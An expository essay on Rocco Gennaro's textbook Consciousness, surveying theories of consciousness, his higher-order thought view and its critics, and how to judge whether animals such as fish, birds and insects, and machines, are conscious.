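# Rocco Gennaro's Textbook Consciousness on Animal and Machine Minds

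## The book and what it means by consciousness

*Consciousness* (2017) is an introductory textbook by Rocco Gennaro, a professor of philosophy at the University of Southern Indiana. The book is about experience. It covers how pains, perceptions and thoughts relate to the brain, what makes some mental states conscious and others not, and which beings have conscious states. Most chapters deal mainly with human minds, but the last numbered chapter, "Animal and Machine Consciousness", covers other animals, computers and robots.

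Gennaro received his doctorate from Syracuse University in 1991 and has written mostly about consciousness since. According to the University of Southern Indiana's profile *Rocco Gennaro*, he is also the philosophy-of-mind editor of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the debates he teaches, he defends higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when its subject has a suitable thought about it.

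The textbook belongs to Routledge's *New Problems of Philosophy*, a series of surveys edited by José Luis Bermúdez of Texas A&M University. Each volume explains a single problem, such as attention (Wayne Wu) or physicalism (Daniel Stoljar), to advanced undergraduates and graduate students. Routledge lists Gennaro's volume with the date 4 October 2016, but the book itself is dated 2017.

### Contents and reception

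After introducing the problem of consciousness, the book covers metaphysics; neuroscience and attention; representational and cognitive theories; psychopathology; and animals and machines. It ends with a short conclusion on future directions. Gennaro's publisher advertises chapter summaries, annotated further reading, a glossary and many strange cases, including phantom limbs, split brains and synaesthesia (in which, for example, hearing a sound also brings an experience of colour). The order suits the chapter on animals and machines, because students have by then met the theories that lead to different conclusions about a bat or a robot.

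*Consciousness* has 243 numbered pages, including a 35-page bibliography. In the roughly two hundred pages of text, one of the five chapters covers both animals and machines.

When the book came out, the University of Southern Indiana's *On the bookshelf* (2017) summed up this chapter in two questions, whether animals can understand other minds and whether artificial intelligence will advance until machines are conscious. Only the second is directly about consciousness. An animal could feel pain without having any idea that other animals feel anything, so evidence that it doesn't understand other minds wouldn't settle whether it is conscious.

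The publisher's page for Gennaro's book carries four endorsements. Jacob Berger recommends it to graduate students and upper-level undergraduates, Nico Orlandi thinks it is accessible to undergraduates generally, and Angela Mendelovici calls it rigorous and readable. Amy Kind praises how it connects consciousness with other topics, including animals and machines. The publisher chose these endorsements, and Kind also wrote the opening chapter of a handbook that Gennaro edited, so they are better evidence of the book's intended audience than of its quality. No independent review of the textbook has turned up in open sources.

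### Gennaro's other texts on the same questions

Gennaro had been writing about this material for students for two decades. His *Mind and Brain* (2020) is the second edition of a dialogue on the mind-body problem first published in 1996. Its topics include other minds, inductive knowledge, the evidence for animal consciousness and the problem of robot minds, and it comes with study questions. *The Routledge Handbook of Consciousness*, which he edited, followed the textbook in 2018. It has 34 chapters, including one on animals and one on robots, and Routledge describes it as a first stop for students and researchers.

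The following sections draw Gennaro's views on animals and machines from three shorter texts, not from the wording of the 2017 chapter. The closest to the book in structure is his article *Consciousness* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It moves from metaphysics through theories to neuroscience and psychopathology, and its last section has the same title as the book's chapter, "Animal and Machine Consciousness". Gennaro's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) dates the article to 2005 and its revision to 2012. The second text is Bright's interview *Higher-Order Thoughts and The Consciousness Paradox*, which took place while Gennaro was writing the textbook and is mostly about his own theory. The third, Gennaro's *Consciousness*, is a 2018 chapter in a Springer encyclopedia of animal cognition and mentions robots only in passing.

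The dates of the three texts matter more for machines than for animals. One text on animals appeared just after the book. The encyclopedia article is the fullest of the three on machines, but it was revised five years before the book, and Gennaro may well have said something different in 2017.

### Senses of the word "conscious"

Gennaro begins his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article by warning that the word "consciousness" is notoriously ambiguous. He mainly uses the sense that comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. In this sense, a mental state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Smelling a rose, for example, feels a certain way to the person smelling it. A bat is conscious if it experiences the world through echolocation, however foreign that experience may be to us. There is nothing it is like to be a table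 or a tree. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, and they often use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of conscious states, such as the redness of a seen red or the hurt of a pain.

Gennaro used the formula again in the introduction to the 2018 *Routledge Handbook of Consciousness*, and Goodrich complained in a review that the handbook's contributors rely on it with hardly any scrutiny. The word "like" normally invites a comparison. "What is it like to be a surgeon?" makes sense because there are other things one might be, but it is much less clear what "What is it like for a human to be a human?" is asking for. The complaint seems fair as a criticism of the wording but weaker as a criticism of the idea. Someone who says there is nothing it is like to be a table means that tables have no pains, sensations or anything else of that kind, and most readers will understand that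 easily.

Goodrich reports that Wayne Wu's chapter in the handbook raises a more practical difficulty, which is how experimenters can use Nagel's definition. Wu expects philosophers and sympathetic scientists to rely on introspection, people's own view of their experiences. This doesn't help with a bat, so for animals the definition specifies the question but provides no method for answering it.

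"Conscious" can describe a whole organism or one of its mental states. An organism has creature consciousness when it is awake, as opposed to asleep or in a coma. A vet uses this sense in saying "the dog is conscious again". State consciousness belongs to a single mental state, such as a pain, perception or desire. A creature that is awake normally has some conscious states, but Gennaro told Bright that a sleeper having a vivid dream may have them without being awake. Sceptics about animals or machines have roughly the opposite case in mind, an animal or robot that is up and active but has no conscious states. Pointing out that an animal is awake therefore doesn't answer them. Most theories of consciousness try to explain state consciousness, which is also the kind disputed in animals and machines.

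Gennaro also distinguishes being conscious of something from attending to it. Bright raised the case of a driver on a familiar road who steers by habit while thinking about something else. Gennaro replied that the driver still has conscious perceptions of the road but pays them little attention, since the driver would crash if the visual field went dark. He classes subliminal perception as unconscious because the person takes in a stimulus without being aware of perceiving it.

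The philosopher Ned Block drew a further distinction in 1995 between phenomenal consciousness and what he called access consciousness. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Seeing a cup on a table is access conscious because the person can use the information to reach for the cup or tell someone where it is, and it would still be access conscious if it had no felt quality. As Gennaro explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, access consciousness concerns what a state does. Some philosophers doubt that it should be called consciousness. Block argued that neither kind implies the other, while others see a closer connection between them.

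This disagreement matters because much of what an observer can establish about a rat or a robot is that it takes in information and uses it flexibly, which is evidence of access. If Block is right, that evidence does not guarantee any experience. Blindsight gives some idea of how perception without experience might work. Patients with damage to the visual cortex are blind in part of the visual field, yet when made to guess, they locate objects there more accurately than chance. It is only a partial example, because the patients have to be pressed to use the information.

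Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself or of one's own mental states, whereas ordinary perception is awareness of things in the world. Gennaro thinks self-consciousness comes in many degrees, from a minimal awareness of one's own body to the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires. He agrees with Kant and Sartre that all consciousness involves some form of it. This makes animals a harder case for him than for many of his colleagues, because on his view a mouse that feels pain must also be in some way aware of its own pain.

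### What a mind is, and who could have one

Dualists hold that the mind is, at least in part, not physical. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gennaro takes "not physical" to mean outside space and undetectable, even in principle, by any instrument of physics. Substance dualists such as Descartes hold that the mind is a separate thing that interacts with the body. Descartes also regarded animals as automata without experience, and Gennaro suggests that this was perhaps partly because he thought they had no immortal souls. But a dualist could grant non-physical minds to dogs, or even to robots. Since no instrument could detect such a mind, examining a brain or a circuit would not directly show whether one is there.

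Property dualism is the more popular form of dualism today. Its defenders accept that there is no separate mental substance but think that conscious properties, such as the felt colour in a visual experience, are neither identical with nor reducible to physical properties. Panpsychists go furthest and attribute some mental aspect to everything, down to the smallest particles. Gennaro calls that view somewhat eccentric and notes that it is unclear how to test it.

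Materialists hold that the mind is physical, and Gennaro gives them an argument from evolution. The more primitive parts of the human brain resemble the brains of other animals, and added layers of brain seem to bring added mental abilities. For example, a well-developed prefrontal cortex lets humans plan in ways that dogs and cats cannot. It therefore seems natural to be a materialist about animal minds, and it would be odd if non-physical conscious states had suddenly appeared with human beings. The argument has some force, though a dualist can escape it by holding that animals have non-physical minds too. Gennaro says openly that it assumes most animals are conscious, so it cannot be used to prove that they are.

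Materialism alone does not settle which physical things have minds. The strictest version, type identity theory, holds that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, as water is to H₂O. The standard objection is that this limits consciousness to organisms with brains like ours. It seems possible that an alien, or an animal built very differently from us, could want a drink just as a human does, a possibility philosophers call multiple realizability. Many materialists have therefore adopted the weaker token identity theory, which holds that each particular desire for a drink is identical to some physical event in the creature that has it, but that these events can differ in kind between a human and an alien.

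Functionalists take this idea further and define a mental state by what it does. Pain, roughly, is the state that bodily damage causes, that leads to avoidance, and that is connected in the right way to other mental states, such as the wish for it to stop. Nearly all functionalists think that something physical has to play this role, but the definition does not mention neurons. A conscious machine therefore looks most possible under functionalism, since silicon might play the role as well as living tissue does.

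Critics reply that two creatures could match in every function while one of them had no qualia. If so, a robot could have states that do everything pain does in a person and still feel nothing, and a functional definition would have missed what Nagel's phrase picks out. This is Block's distinction again, applied to what pain is. The dispute matters less for animals, because a mammal resembles us in both tissue and behaviour. A type identity theorist and a functionalist can both accept that a mammal suffers, but they would have to disagree about a robot.

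### The problem of other minds

Someone who accepts one of these views still has to find out whether a particular being is conscious. With animals and machines, this raises an old philosophical question about human beings, known as the problem of other minds. Each of us is aware of our own experiences fairly directly but learns about other people's only through what they do and say, so how does anyone know that other people have experiences at all? Gennaro notes that the problem has no generally accepted solution, and that in practice most people assume others have minds like theirs. People have real doubts even about other humans when a patient is in a coma or a persistent vegetative state.

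Animals make the problem harder because they cannot describe their experiences. They communicate with one another and with us, but no attempt to teach them a human-like language has gone far enough to settle the matter. Gennaro concludes that our knowledge of their minds must be less certain than our knowledge of our own. But he thinks inductive evidence from behaviour, communication, learning and brains is enough to make it reasonable to believe that most animals are conscious.

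A machine may well produce the words that animals lack, but Gennaro points out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that using the word "red" does not ensure a sensation of red. He wonders whether a robot could really experience the smell of a rose, and how we could know either way. The two arguments he discusses there, Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence and John Searle's Chinese room, are largely about how much a machine's words prove. In the 2018 chapter he adds that it is unclear whether a robot's use of language is enough for consciousness, perhaps partly because robots share no biological history with us. A dog does share that history, though it cannot speak, so anyone who infers a dog's pain from its yelp needs to explain why the same yelp from a robot should count for less.

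## Theories of consciousness and Gennaro's own position

One way to decide about the dog and the robot would be to find out what makes a pain conscious and then look for it in each of them. In his survey for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gennaro asks the more general question of what makes a mental state conscious. Perceptions and desires can be unconscious, since people perceive things subliminally and act on desires they don't know they have. A theory of consciousness should identify what conscious states have that unconscious ones lack.

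Most of the theories Gennaro covers explain consciousness in terms of something else. Francis Crick and Christof Koch explained it directly in terms of the brain, proposing in 1990 that mental states become conscious when large numbers of neurons fire in synchrony at 35 to 75 cycles a second. They have acknowledged that this is at best necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. Gennaro prefers to explain consciousness first in terms of mental representations, which are states that are about something, as a perception of a tree is about the tree. He then looks to neuroscience to explain how the brain produces these representations.

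### The rival theories

First-order representationalists think that a conscious experience needs only the right kind of representation of the world or the body. In the version Gennaro discusses most, Michael Tye's, the representation must be "poised", meaning ready to affect beliefs and desires directly, as feeling hungry immediately produces a desire to eat. Critics object that pains and anxiety don't seem to be about anything. Tye answers that a pain represents a part of the body, and Gennaro finds his replies to such counterexamples convincing. Gennaro worries more about the word "poised", because it describes what a state does, which sounds like Block's access consciousness, and because it is hard to see why an unconscious state couldn't be poised too.

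Higher-order theorists also require the subject to represent the mental state itself. David Armstrong and William Lycan took this further representation to be a kind of inner perception that scans one's own mental states. Gennaro mainly objects that inner perception has no obvious sense organ and, unlike seeing and hearing, no sensory quality of its own. Lycan conceded the difference but thought the theory had other advantages. He gave up the theory in 2014, when he came to think that attention to a state is enough to make it conscious and that attention doesn't represent what it selects.

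David Rosenthal, whose theory Gennaro modifies, holds that the further representation is a thought, which contains concepts. The most common objection is that animals and infants seem unable to have such thoughts. Peter Carruthers proposed that a conscious state need only be available to higher-order thoughts, partly because an actual thought for every detail of an experience would take up an implausible amount of the brain. Rosenthal replied that someone merely disposed to think about a thing is only potentially aware of it. Carruthers has since abandoned the higher-order approach and now defends a first-order theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, which he and Gennaro wrote together.

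Uriah Kriegel's self-representational theory does without the second state. A conscious desire for a beer is about both the beer and itself, and Kriegel thinks the person has a faint, peripheral awareness of the desire even while attending to the beer. Gennaro objects that he finds no such awareness in his own experience when he is listening to a band or building a bookcase. This objection is weak, since Kriegel can reply that he does find it, and it is hard to see how either could prove the other wrong.

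Two further theories do not start from representation. The psychologist Bernard Baars describes the mind as a global workspace in which unconscious processes compete for attention, and consciousness consists in broadcasting the winners' information to the whole system. Gennaro asks whether this explains only access consciousness and leaves out how experiences feel. Daniel Dennett denies that experience comes together in a single place in the brain. On his Multiple Drafts Model, many processes interpret information in parallel and keep revising the results, and the self is a narrative that emerges from them over time. He also rejects the idea that qualia mark a clear line between conscious and unconscious states. Critics usually object that he explains consciousness away.

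### The argument for higher-order thoughts

Gennaro gives a fuller account of his preferred theory in a second article, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*. He begins with the Transitivity Principle, the claim that the subject of a conscious state is always in some way aware of being in it. He thinks the alternative is close to a contradiction. If I were totally unaware of a perception, as I am of a subliminal one, we would call it unconscious. Lycan built an argument on this principle in 2001, before he changed his mind:

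1. The subject of a conscious state is aware of being in it.
2. This awareness is "of" the state in the sense of being about it.
3. A mental state can be about something only by representing it.
4. So to be aware of a mental state is to represent it (from 2 and 3).
5. So every conscious state is one that another of the subject's mental states represents (from 1 and 4).

Lycan now rejects the second step. He thinks attention can make us aware of a state without representing it, perhaps through a direct relation that philosophers call acquaintance. Gennaro replies that this only replaces a difficult problem with a deeper one, because nobody has explained what acquaintance is. The word "another" in the conclusion is also open to question, because the premises require something to represent the conscious state but don't rule out Kriegel's view that the state represents itself.

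The argument also doesn't show that the representation has to be a thought. To support that claim, Gennaro relies on Kant's idea that experience needs both passively received sensory input and an active understanding that applies concepts to it. He thinks inner perception would be too passive to apply concepts. Rosenthal offers a different reason. When a state is unconscious, its subject has no thought about it, and when someone introspects a state, they have a conscious thought about it. Ordinary conscious states fall somewhere in between, which would make sense if the subject had an unconscious thought about them. The argument is suggestive, but something other than an unconscious thought might also explain the intermediate case.

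### One desire at three stages

Gennaro's usual example is his own desire to write a good chapter. If he is completely unaware of the desire, it is unconscious, although it may still affect what he does. It becomes conscious when he also has a higher-order thought that he has this desire. He doesn't notice that thought, because his attention is on the chapter and the computer screen. If he then stops to reflect on the desire, the higher-order thought becomes conscious too, because he now has a third-order thought about it.

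| | The desire | Thought about the desire | Thought about that thought | His attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious desire | Unconscious | None | None | Elsewhere |
| Conscious desire | Conscious | Unconscious | None | On the chapter and screen |
| Introspected desire | Conscious | Conscious | Unconscious | On the desire |

The higher-order thought must also arise without conscious inference. A person might consciously infer from a session with a psychiatrist that they want to kill their boss. They would then have a thought about that desire, but the desire might still lack any characteristic feel. Higher-order theorists don't want to count it as conscious in the relevant sense.

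The example also helps answer the charge of infinite regress. If a desire were conscious only because of a conscious thought about it, that thought would need another conscious thought to make it conscious, and so on. The definition would also be circular, since it would explain one conscious state by another. Gennaro replies, as Rosenthal does, that the highest thought in the series is always unconscious, so the series stops there. An ordinary conscious desire needs one thought about it, and an introspected desire needs two thoughts above it.

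This answers the charge, but it makes the Transitivity Principle a little less obvious. Most people who agree that they are aware of their conscious desires probably don't have an unconscious awareness in mind. A higher-order theorist has to persuade them that unconscious awareness still counts as awareness, and Rosenthal's argument about the gap is one attempt to do so.

### Gennaro's version and the seven theses

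Rosenthal holds that the higher-order thought is separate from the state it makes conscious. Gennaro thinks it is better to treat the two as parts of one complex state, with the first part directed at the world and the second directed at the first. He calls this the wide intrinsicality view. It resembles Kriegel's theory, except that Gennaro takes the second part to be unconscious when the person is not introspecting.

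In *Misrepresentation, Empty HOTs, and Intrinsic HOTs* (2015), a reply to a critic, Gennaro argues that it would be odd if something entirely outside a brain state made that state conscious. He expects neuroscientists to find that both parts belong to a single conscious brain state, linked by feedback loops. He also thinks his view better explains how concepts affect experience. For example, someone who learns to apply concepts such as "dry" and "heavy" in a wine-tasting course may have different taste experiences than before. Surprisingly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article he wrote with Carruthers is lukewarm about his view. They write that it is not always clear what the complex state offers that a separate higher-order thought would not.

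*The Consciousness Paradox*, Gennaro's 2012 book, is an attempt to hold seven views together. He listed them for Bright:

1. Some version of higher-order thought theory is true.
2. The hard problem, of explaining how or why brain activity gives rise to experience, has a solution.
3. The subject's own concepts structure all conscious experience.
4. We acquire the vast majority of our concepts, although a core group is innate.
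5. Infants have conscious mental states.
6. Most animals do too.
7. There is a plausible account of how the brain could produce higher-order thoughts, and it can guide research.

Each has some appeal alone, but they seem hard to hold together. If every experience requires concepts, including concepts of one's own mental states, then a newborn or a squirrel seems unlikely to have any experiences. We also seem to need experiences to acquire any concepts. Gennaro answers with the innate core. The philosopher Richard Brown, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that this core includes concepts of objects, space, time, cause, number and self. Infants can therefore have coherent experiences from the start, and these become richer as they learn more concepts. For animals, Gennaro relies on experimental evidence that they can have suitably simple thoughts about their own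 states.

The seventh thesis has led to a dispute about the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Some higher-order theorists think higher-order thoughts occur there, but Gennaro disagrees. He concedes that if all higher-order thoughts require prefrontal activity, and infants and most animals have little or none, then either those creatures have no experiences or his theory is false. In *Higher-Order Thoughts, Neural Realization, and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Gennaro (2016) points out that people absorbed in a film show little prefrontal activity, and that even lobotomies do not eliminate basic experience. He suspects that prefrontal activity in other experiments comes from asking people to report what they see. Brown is not convinced. In one of these experiments, subjects pressed a button to show which shape had appeared and then said whether they had seen it or guessed.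 Brown thinks this requires a judgment about the shape, not introspection.

Rival theorists have also begun adversarial collaborations, in which they agree in advance on experiments and on the results each theory predicts. In their January 2026 revision of the Stanford article, Carruthers and Gennaro (2026) still treat the role of the prefrontal cortex as an open question. Imaging studies often find more prefrontal activity when a perception is conscious, but damage to the area seems to leave much of visual experience intact. The two sides also disagree about how much of the activity reflects attention and reporting.

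### Rocks and mistaken thoughts

In 1993 Alvin Goldman raised what philosophers now call the problem of the rock. When I think about a rock, the rock does not become conscious, so why should a desire become conscious when I think about it? Gennaro replies that a rock is not a mental state, and that higher-order theorists are only trying to explain how mental states become conscious. On his own version of higher-order theory, a desire can become part of a complex mental state, which a rock cannot do.

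Brown thinks this leaves the original question unanswered, because it explains why rocks are excluded but not why a thought about a desire should have any such effect. Gennaro answers that conscious experience presupposes the concepts in higher-order thoughts. Someone looking at a tree, for example, sees it as a tree and as brown partly by applying those two concepts to what the eyes take in. According to Brown, Gennaro says it isn't legitimate to ask further why applying the concepts produces experience. But a first-order state could contain the same concepts, and Brown asks why they would produce no experience there. This seems a reasonable question to put to someone who holds that the hard problem can be solved.

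A higher-order thought can also be mistaken. Suppose my visual system registers red, but my higher-order thought is that I am seeing green. If I experience red, the thought has made no difference to my experience, but if I experience green, the perception seems irrelevant. Rosenthal thinks I would experience green. In his view, consciousness is a matter of how one's mental life appears to one, and the higher-order thought determines this even when there is no perception for it to be about. He cites dental patients who report pain although the relevant nerves are completely destroyed. Carruthers and Gennaro note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the patients' fear and expectation may instead cause a real pain.

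Gennaro holds that in such a case there is no conscious colour experience. His theory is supposed to explain consciousness through a relation between two states, and he doesn't see how an unconscious thought could produce an experience on its own. He allows that introspection can be mistaken, but introspection involves a conscious thought. He requires only a partial match between the thought and its target. For example, a patient with visual agnosia may be unable to recognize a whistle because the higher-order thought contains only concepts such as "silver", "roundish" and "object". The patient still has an experience, though an impoverished one. Gennaro does rule out an experience that combines incompatible concepts, such as all red and all green.

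Brown traces the disagreement to two readings of the Transitivity Principle. Gennaro starts from an existing state and asks what makes it conscious. Brown and Rosenthal start from the subject, who is aware of *himself or herself* as being in a state and may be wrong about it. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025) also begins with the second reading. On that reading, a mistaken thought poses no special difficulty, because the experience matches the thought. It also explains why thinking about a rock doesn't make the rock conscious, since a rock is not a state that people can be aware of themselves as being in.

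Brown mainly objects that the matching requirement is ad hoc. Gennaro accepts that the higher-order thought determines what an experience is like when it matches the perception, so Brown asks why there should be no experience when the two don't match. This objection seems to me stronger for mismatches than for thoughts with no target. If consciousness depends on a relation between two states, there is no consciousness when one of them is missing. In a mismatch, though, both states are present and one is about the other, so Gennaro needs a further reason to deny that there is an experience. Brown adds that Gennaro lets even mistaken introspective thoughts determine how things appear, without explaining why thoughts one level down should be different.

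Brown's alternative also has a problem. Ned Block has objected that a mere thought that one is in pain should not be awful in the way that pain is. If there is no pain for the thought to be about, it is mysterious where the awfulness comes from. Gennaro can say that there is no awfulness in such a case, but this answer relies on a matching rule that he has not fully justified.

### How he treats his rivals

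The publisher describes Gennaro's textbook as a "fair-minded critical survey", and his encyclopedia article gives some idea of how he writes one. He is open about the weaknesses of his own approach, listing four objections to higher-order theories, including those about the rock and the mistaken thought. He is also generous to Tye. Students could learn from the article why many philosophers reject Gennaro's view.

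Gennaro is less even in the space he gives each theory and in his replies to objections. He discusses higher-order and self-representational theories at length, often citing his own work, but gives Baars and Dennett a paragraph each. He answers each of the four objections to higher-order theories, but he doesn't answer the objections to Baars and Dennett that end their part of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey. A defender of Baars might reply that nothing is left to explain once we know how information becomes available throughout the mind. Gennaro would disagree, but a student who had read only his survey might not realize that a defender could give this reply.

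## How to judge whether an animal is conscious

Philosophers disagree about what makes a mental state conscious, and Gennaro mostly tries to judge animals without settling that question first. His 2018 chapter is largely about behaviour and brains. He turns to higher-order thoughts only at the end, to argue that his own theory doesn't rule out the animals he has already accepted as conscious.

### Two inferences to other minds

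The argument by analogy starts from one's own experience. People know how they feel when they cry out and clutch an injured leg, so when a dog or a chicken behaves much the same way, it seems reasonable to think it feels something similar. The argument assumes that the feeling causes the behaviour. Gennaro doubts that people usually go through these steps consciously, since most owners take it for granted that their dog is in pain. But he finds the reasoning in Locke, Hume, Mill and Russell.

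The standard objection to the argument from analogy is that it generalises from a single case, since I have observed the connection between pain and behaviour only in myself. Gennaro replies that the argument can instead go from humans in general to most members of another species. Allen-Hermanson, in *Animal Consciousness*, a chapter of the handbook that Gennaro edited, points out that this assumes we already know that other humans are conscious. If we know that without an analogy, why do we need one for animals? One possible answer is that other people can describe their experiences and animals can't.

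Deciding which similarities should count is harder. Descartes observed that animals match or surpass us only in things we do without thinking, such as walking and eating. If he was right, the resemblance suggests that animals do these things unconsciously, as we do. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux makes a similar point about fear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, he thinks much of what we call a fear response, in humans and other mammals, comes from a survival circuit separate from the mechanisms of conscious fear.

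Inference to the best explanation doesn't depend on self-observation. Physicists accept electrons, which nobody has seen, because they explain what people observe, and an animal's pain might explain its behaviour in the same way. Gennaro adds a "likelihood" principle, on which an observation favours one hypothesis over another if only the first would lead us to expect it. For example, chickens in crippling conditions choose feed containing a painkiller far more often than feed without it. We would expect this if they were in pain, but it would be rather surprising if they felt nothing.

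Allen-Hermanson sees an advantage in this inference because it can extend to creatures quite unlike us. But it requires some idea of what consciousness does. A sceptic can suggest that an unconscious state makes the chicken prefer the medicated feed, and that hypothesis predicts the same choice. To prefer the conscious explanation, we need a reason to think unconscious processing couldn't produce this choice equally well, and theories of consciousness disagree about whether it could.

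### Four criteria and how to count them

Gennaro sorts the evidence under four headings:

1. Nonverbal behaviour, such as a dog's reaction when someone steps on its leg.
2. The ability to use language or to communicate.
3. Learning, problem solving and creativity.
4. A brain built like a human one.

Rocks, tables and trees meet none of these four criteria. Trees are alive, but they don't move away from a chainsaw. Normal adult humans meet all four, and most animals fall in between. According to Gennaro, the more criteria an animal meets, the more likely it is to be conscious. If it meets fewer than two, he thinks it reasonable to infer that it isn't.

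Gennaro doesn't regard any criterion as necessary. A paralysed person may be conscious without moving or communicating, and some primitive organisms might have experiences without being able to solve problems. Requiring human-like language would be too strict, although Daniel Dennett comes close to requiring it because he thinks the conscious self is a kind of story we tell ourselves.

No criterion is sufficient either. Honeybees communicate the location of food through elaborate dances, and spiders build sophisticated webs, but neither ability shows that they have experiences. The same is true of robots that use language. Gennaro gives no counterexample for brain structure, but a person under general anaesthetic would be one, since they have a human brain but are not conscious.

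The counting rule is less useful than it looks. An ant avoids harm and communicates with other ants, so it arguably meets two criteria, yet Gennaro considers the case for ants weaker than the case for bees. He can say this because he also holds that animals meet each criterion to very different degrees, and in practice his judgments depend mostly on these degrees. The first three criteria also overlap. An ape that invents a way to reach food is behaving, learning and solving a problem at once, so its invention is not three independent pieces of evidence.

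Flexible behavior is probably a better guide than the count. An animal that adjusts to unpredictable challenges seems more likely to be thinking about its situation than one that always responds in the same way. Gennaro also cites research by Anil Seth and colleagues that links consciousness to signals passing back and forth between the thalamus and the cortex. All mammals have the anatomy needed for this signaling.

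### Morgan's Canon

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule that scientists still quote. It forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. On a quick reading, this means we should explain a dog's yelp without mentioning pain whenever we can.

Morgan introduced his Canon to correct for the tendency to make animals too human, not to deny that they have minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned by analogy in two steps, from his own mind to other people's and from people's minds to animals'. Margaret Floy Washburn, whose textbook *The Animal Mind* appeared in 1908, endorsed the Canon but still speculated about the experiences of amoebae. She took it as a warning against attributing complex conscious states where simpler ones would do.

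Gennaro agrees that we shouldn't overestimate animals, but he thinks simplicity can also count in favour of attributing minds to them. He cites the philosopher Derek Browne, who argued that it is simpler to explain similar, complex patterns of behaviour by similar psychological mechanisms. If a monkey and a human perform similarly on several tasks, a sceptic may need a different low-level explanation for the monkey's performance on each task, while a single mental ability would explain all of them.

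One might want to keep either the animal's mind or the overall set of explanations simple, but simplifying one can complicate the other. Browne's argument seems strongest for our close relatives, which probably inherited the same mechanism from a common ancestor. It is weaker for an octopus, whose abilities evolved largely separately from ours.

### Do fish feel pain?

Fish are a good test of the method because their behaviour and their brains seem to support different answers. The dispute over whether fish feel pain begins with nociception, the capacity to detect stimuli that may damage the body. Leeches and snails have neurons specialised for it, called nociceptors, and nociception persists in animals with severed spinal cords. Gennaro concludes that nociceptors alone are little reason to infer felt pain.

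In humans, pain involves at least two areas of the cortex. People with damage to the somatosensory cortex still feel an unpleasant sensation but no longer really describe it as pain. The anterior cingulate cortex is more involved in the unpleasantness. Fish have no anterior cingulate and no neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain. In 2002 James Rose argued that they may therefore have only unconscious nociception, or else not be bothered by pain. Brian Key later argued that fish lack the microcircuits and connections that feeling pain requires.

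Lynne Sneddon and her colleagues disagree. They point out that trout have nociceptors and respond well to painkillers after exposure to noxious stimuli, and Gennaro adds that fish react to morphine much as we do. This is some evidence that fish feel pain, but a drug that blocked only unconscious nociception might have the same effect. Gennaro also mentions trade-offs, which are harder to dismiss. Fish make fewer attempts to feed as electric shocks get stronger, but this changes as they go longer without food. A simple reflex wouldn't involve weighing hunger against shocks.

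In a 2016 book on animal consciousness, the philosopher Michael Tye argues that similar effects probably have similar causes. If pain causes a certain behaviour in us, we may therefore infer that it causes the same behaviour in another animal, such as a fish. He thinks the burden of proof is on the sceptic, because we should give up this inference only if we have a defeater, a reason to think that the fish's behaviour has a cause incompatible with pain.

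Tye doesn't think a missing neocortex by itself defeats the case for consciousness. Some people develop without a neocortex and still seem to have conscious states, which suggests that other parts of the brain can take over its functions. Birds have no neocortex either, but they have some of the ancient types of neuron found in ours. Gennaro considers the evidence for pain in birds strong, so he can't treat the missing neocortex as decisive in fish.

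A follower of Key could accept all this about birds. On that view, consciousness depends on having the right circuits, and birds might have them while fish don't. The dispute is then about which features of the cortex make human pain conscious. Gennaro leaves that open, though he gives Tye's position more space than Key's and notes that many commentators have replied to Key.

Peter Carruthers has a more general objection to Tye, which Simon describes in a review of Carruthers's 2019 book, *Human and Animal Minds*. The principle about similar causes is useful only if we already know which of our own actions come from conscious rather than unconscious perception. For example, a hooked fish might struggle as a person would, but if our own struggling came from an unconscious reflex, the similarity would not be evidence that the fish feels pain. This is a serious difficulty for Tye because he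 wants to settle the question about animals before choosing a theory of consciousness.

### Insects, octopuses and a shifting grey area

Insects don't protect injured body parts as mammals do, which counts against insect pain, although they might feel pain and be trying to survive in spite of it. In favour of insect consciousness, bees can recognise human faces from unfamiliar angles. Colin Klein and Andrew Barron also argued in 2016 that the insect brain performs functions like those of the vertebrate midbrain, which they think supports basic experience. Octopuses are clever enough to unscrew a jar from the inside, but over two-thirds of their neurons are in their arms, so Gennaro finds it hard to be entirely confident that they are conscious.

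Gennaro has changed which animals he treats as doubtful cases. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he lists small rodents, some birds and fish, and especially various insects as cases where one might legitimately doubt consciousness. In 2018 he still includes birds among the harder cases, but says neuroanatomy and physiology strongly indicate conscious pain in both mammals and birds. Since rodents are mammals, this removes the doubt about them too.

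The difference may be smaller than it looks, since "legitimate doubts" can mean only that a reasonable person might hesitate. In 2012, the year he revised the encyclopedia article, Gennaro was already using the memory of scrub jays to defend his theory in *The Consciousness Paradox*, so he probably was not very doubtful about birds.

### Does higher-order thought theory exclude animals?

Gennaro's theory needs that defence because it implies that a pig in conscious pain also has something like the thought "I am in pain". William Seager and others have argued that few animals can have thoughts that sophisticated.

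In work published in 2000 and 2005, Carruthers defended a higher-order theory and accepted the conclusion that most animals have no conscious states. He now holds that consciousness depends on a global workspace. According to Simon, he also thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious.

Many animals have something like a global workspace, but none has exactly the human one. Carruthers thinks our concept of experience doesn't settle how similar an animal's workspace has to be for the animal to be conscious. A goldfish would then be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, and he accepts that the same is true of human infants. He still thinks an animal's pain or frustrated desire might matter morally even without being conscious, so he doesn't conclude that we may treat animals as we like.

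Simon isn't persuaded. The word "conscious" might refer to a natural category, as "gold" does, even if people who use it can't say exactly where the category ends. In that case, there would be a fact about whether the goldfish is conscious, but we wouldn't know it.

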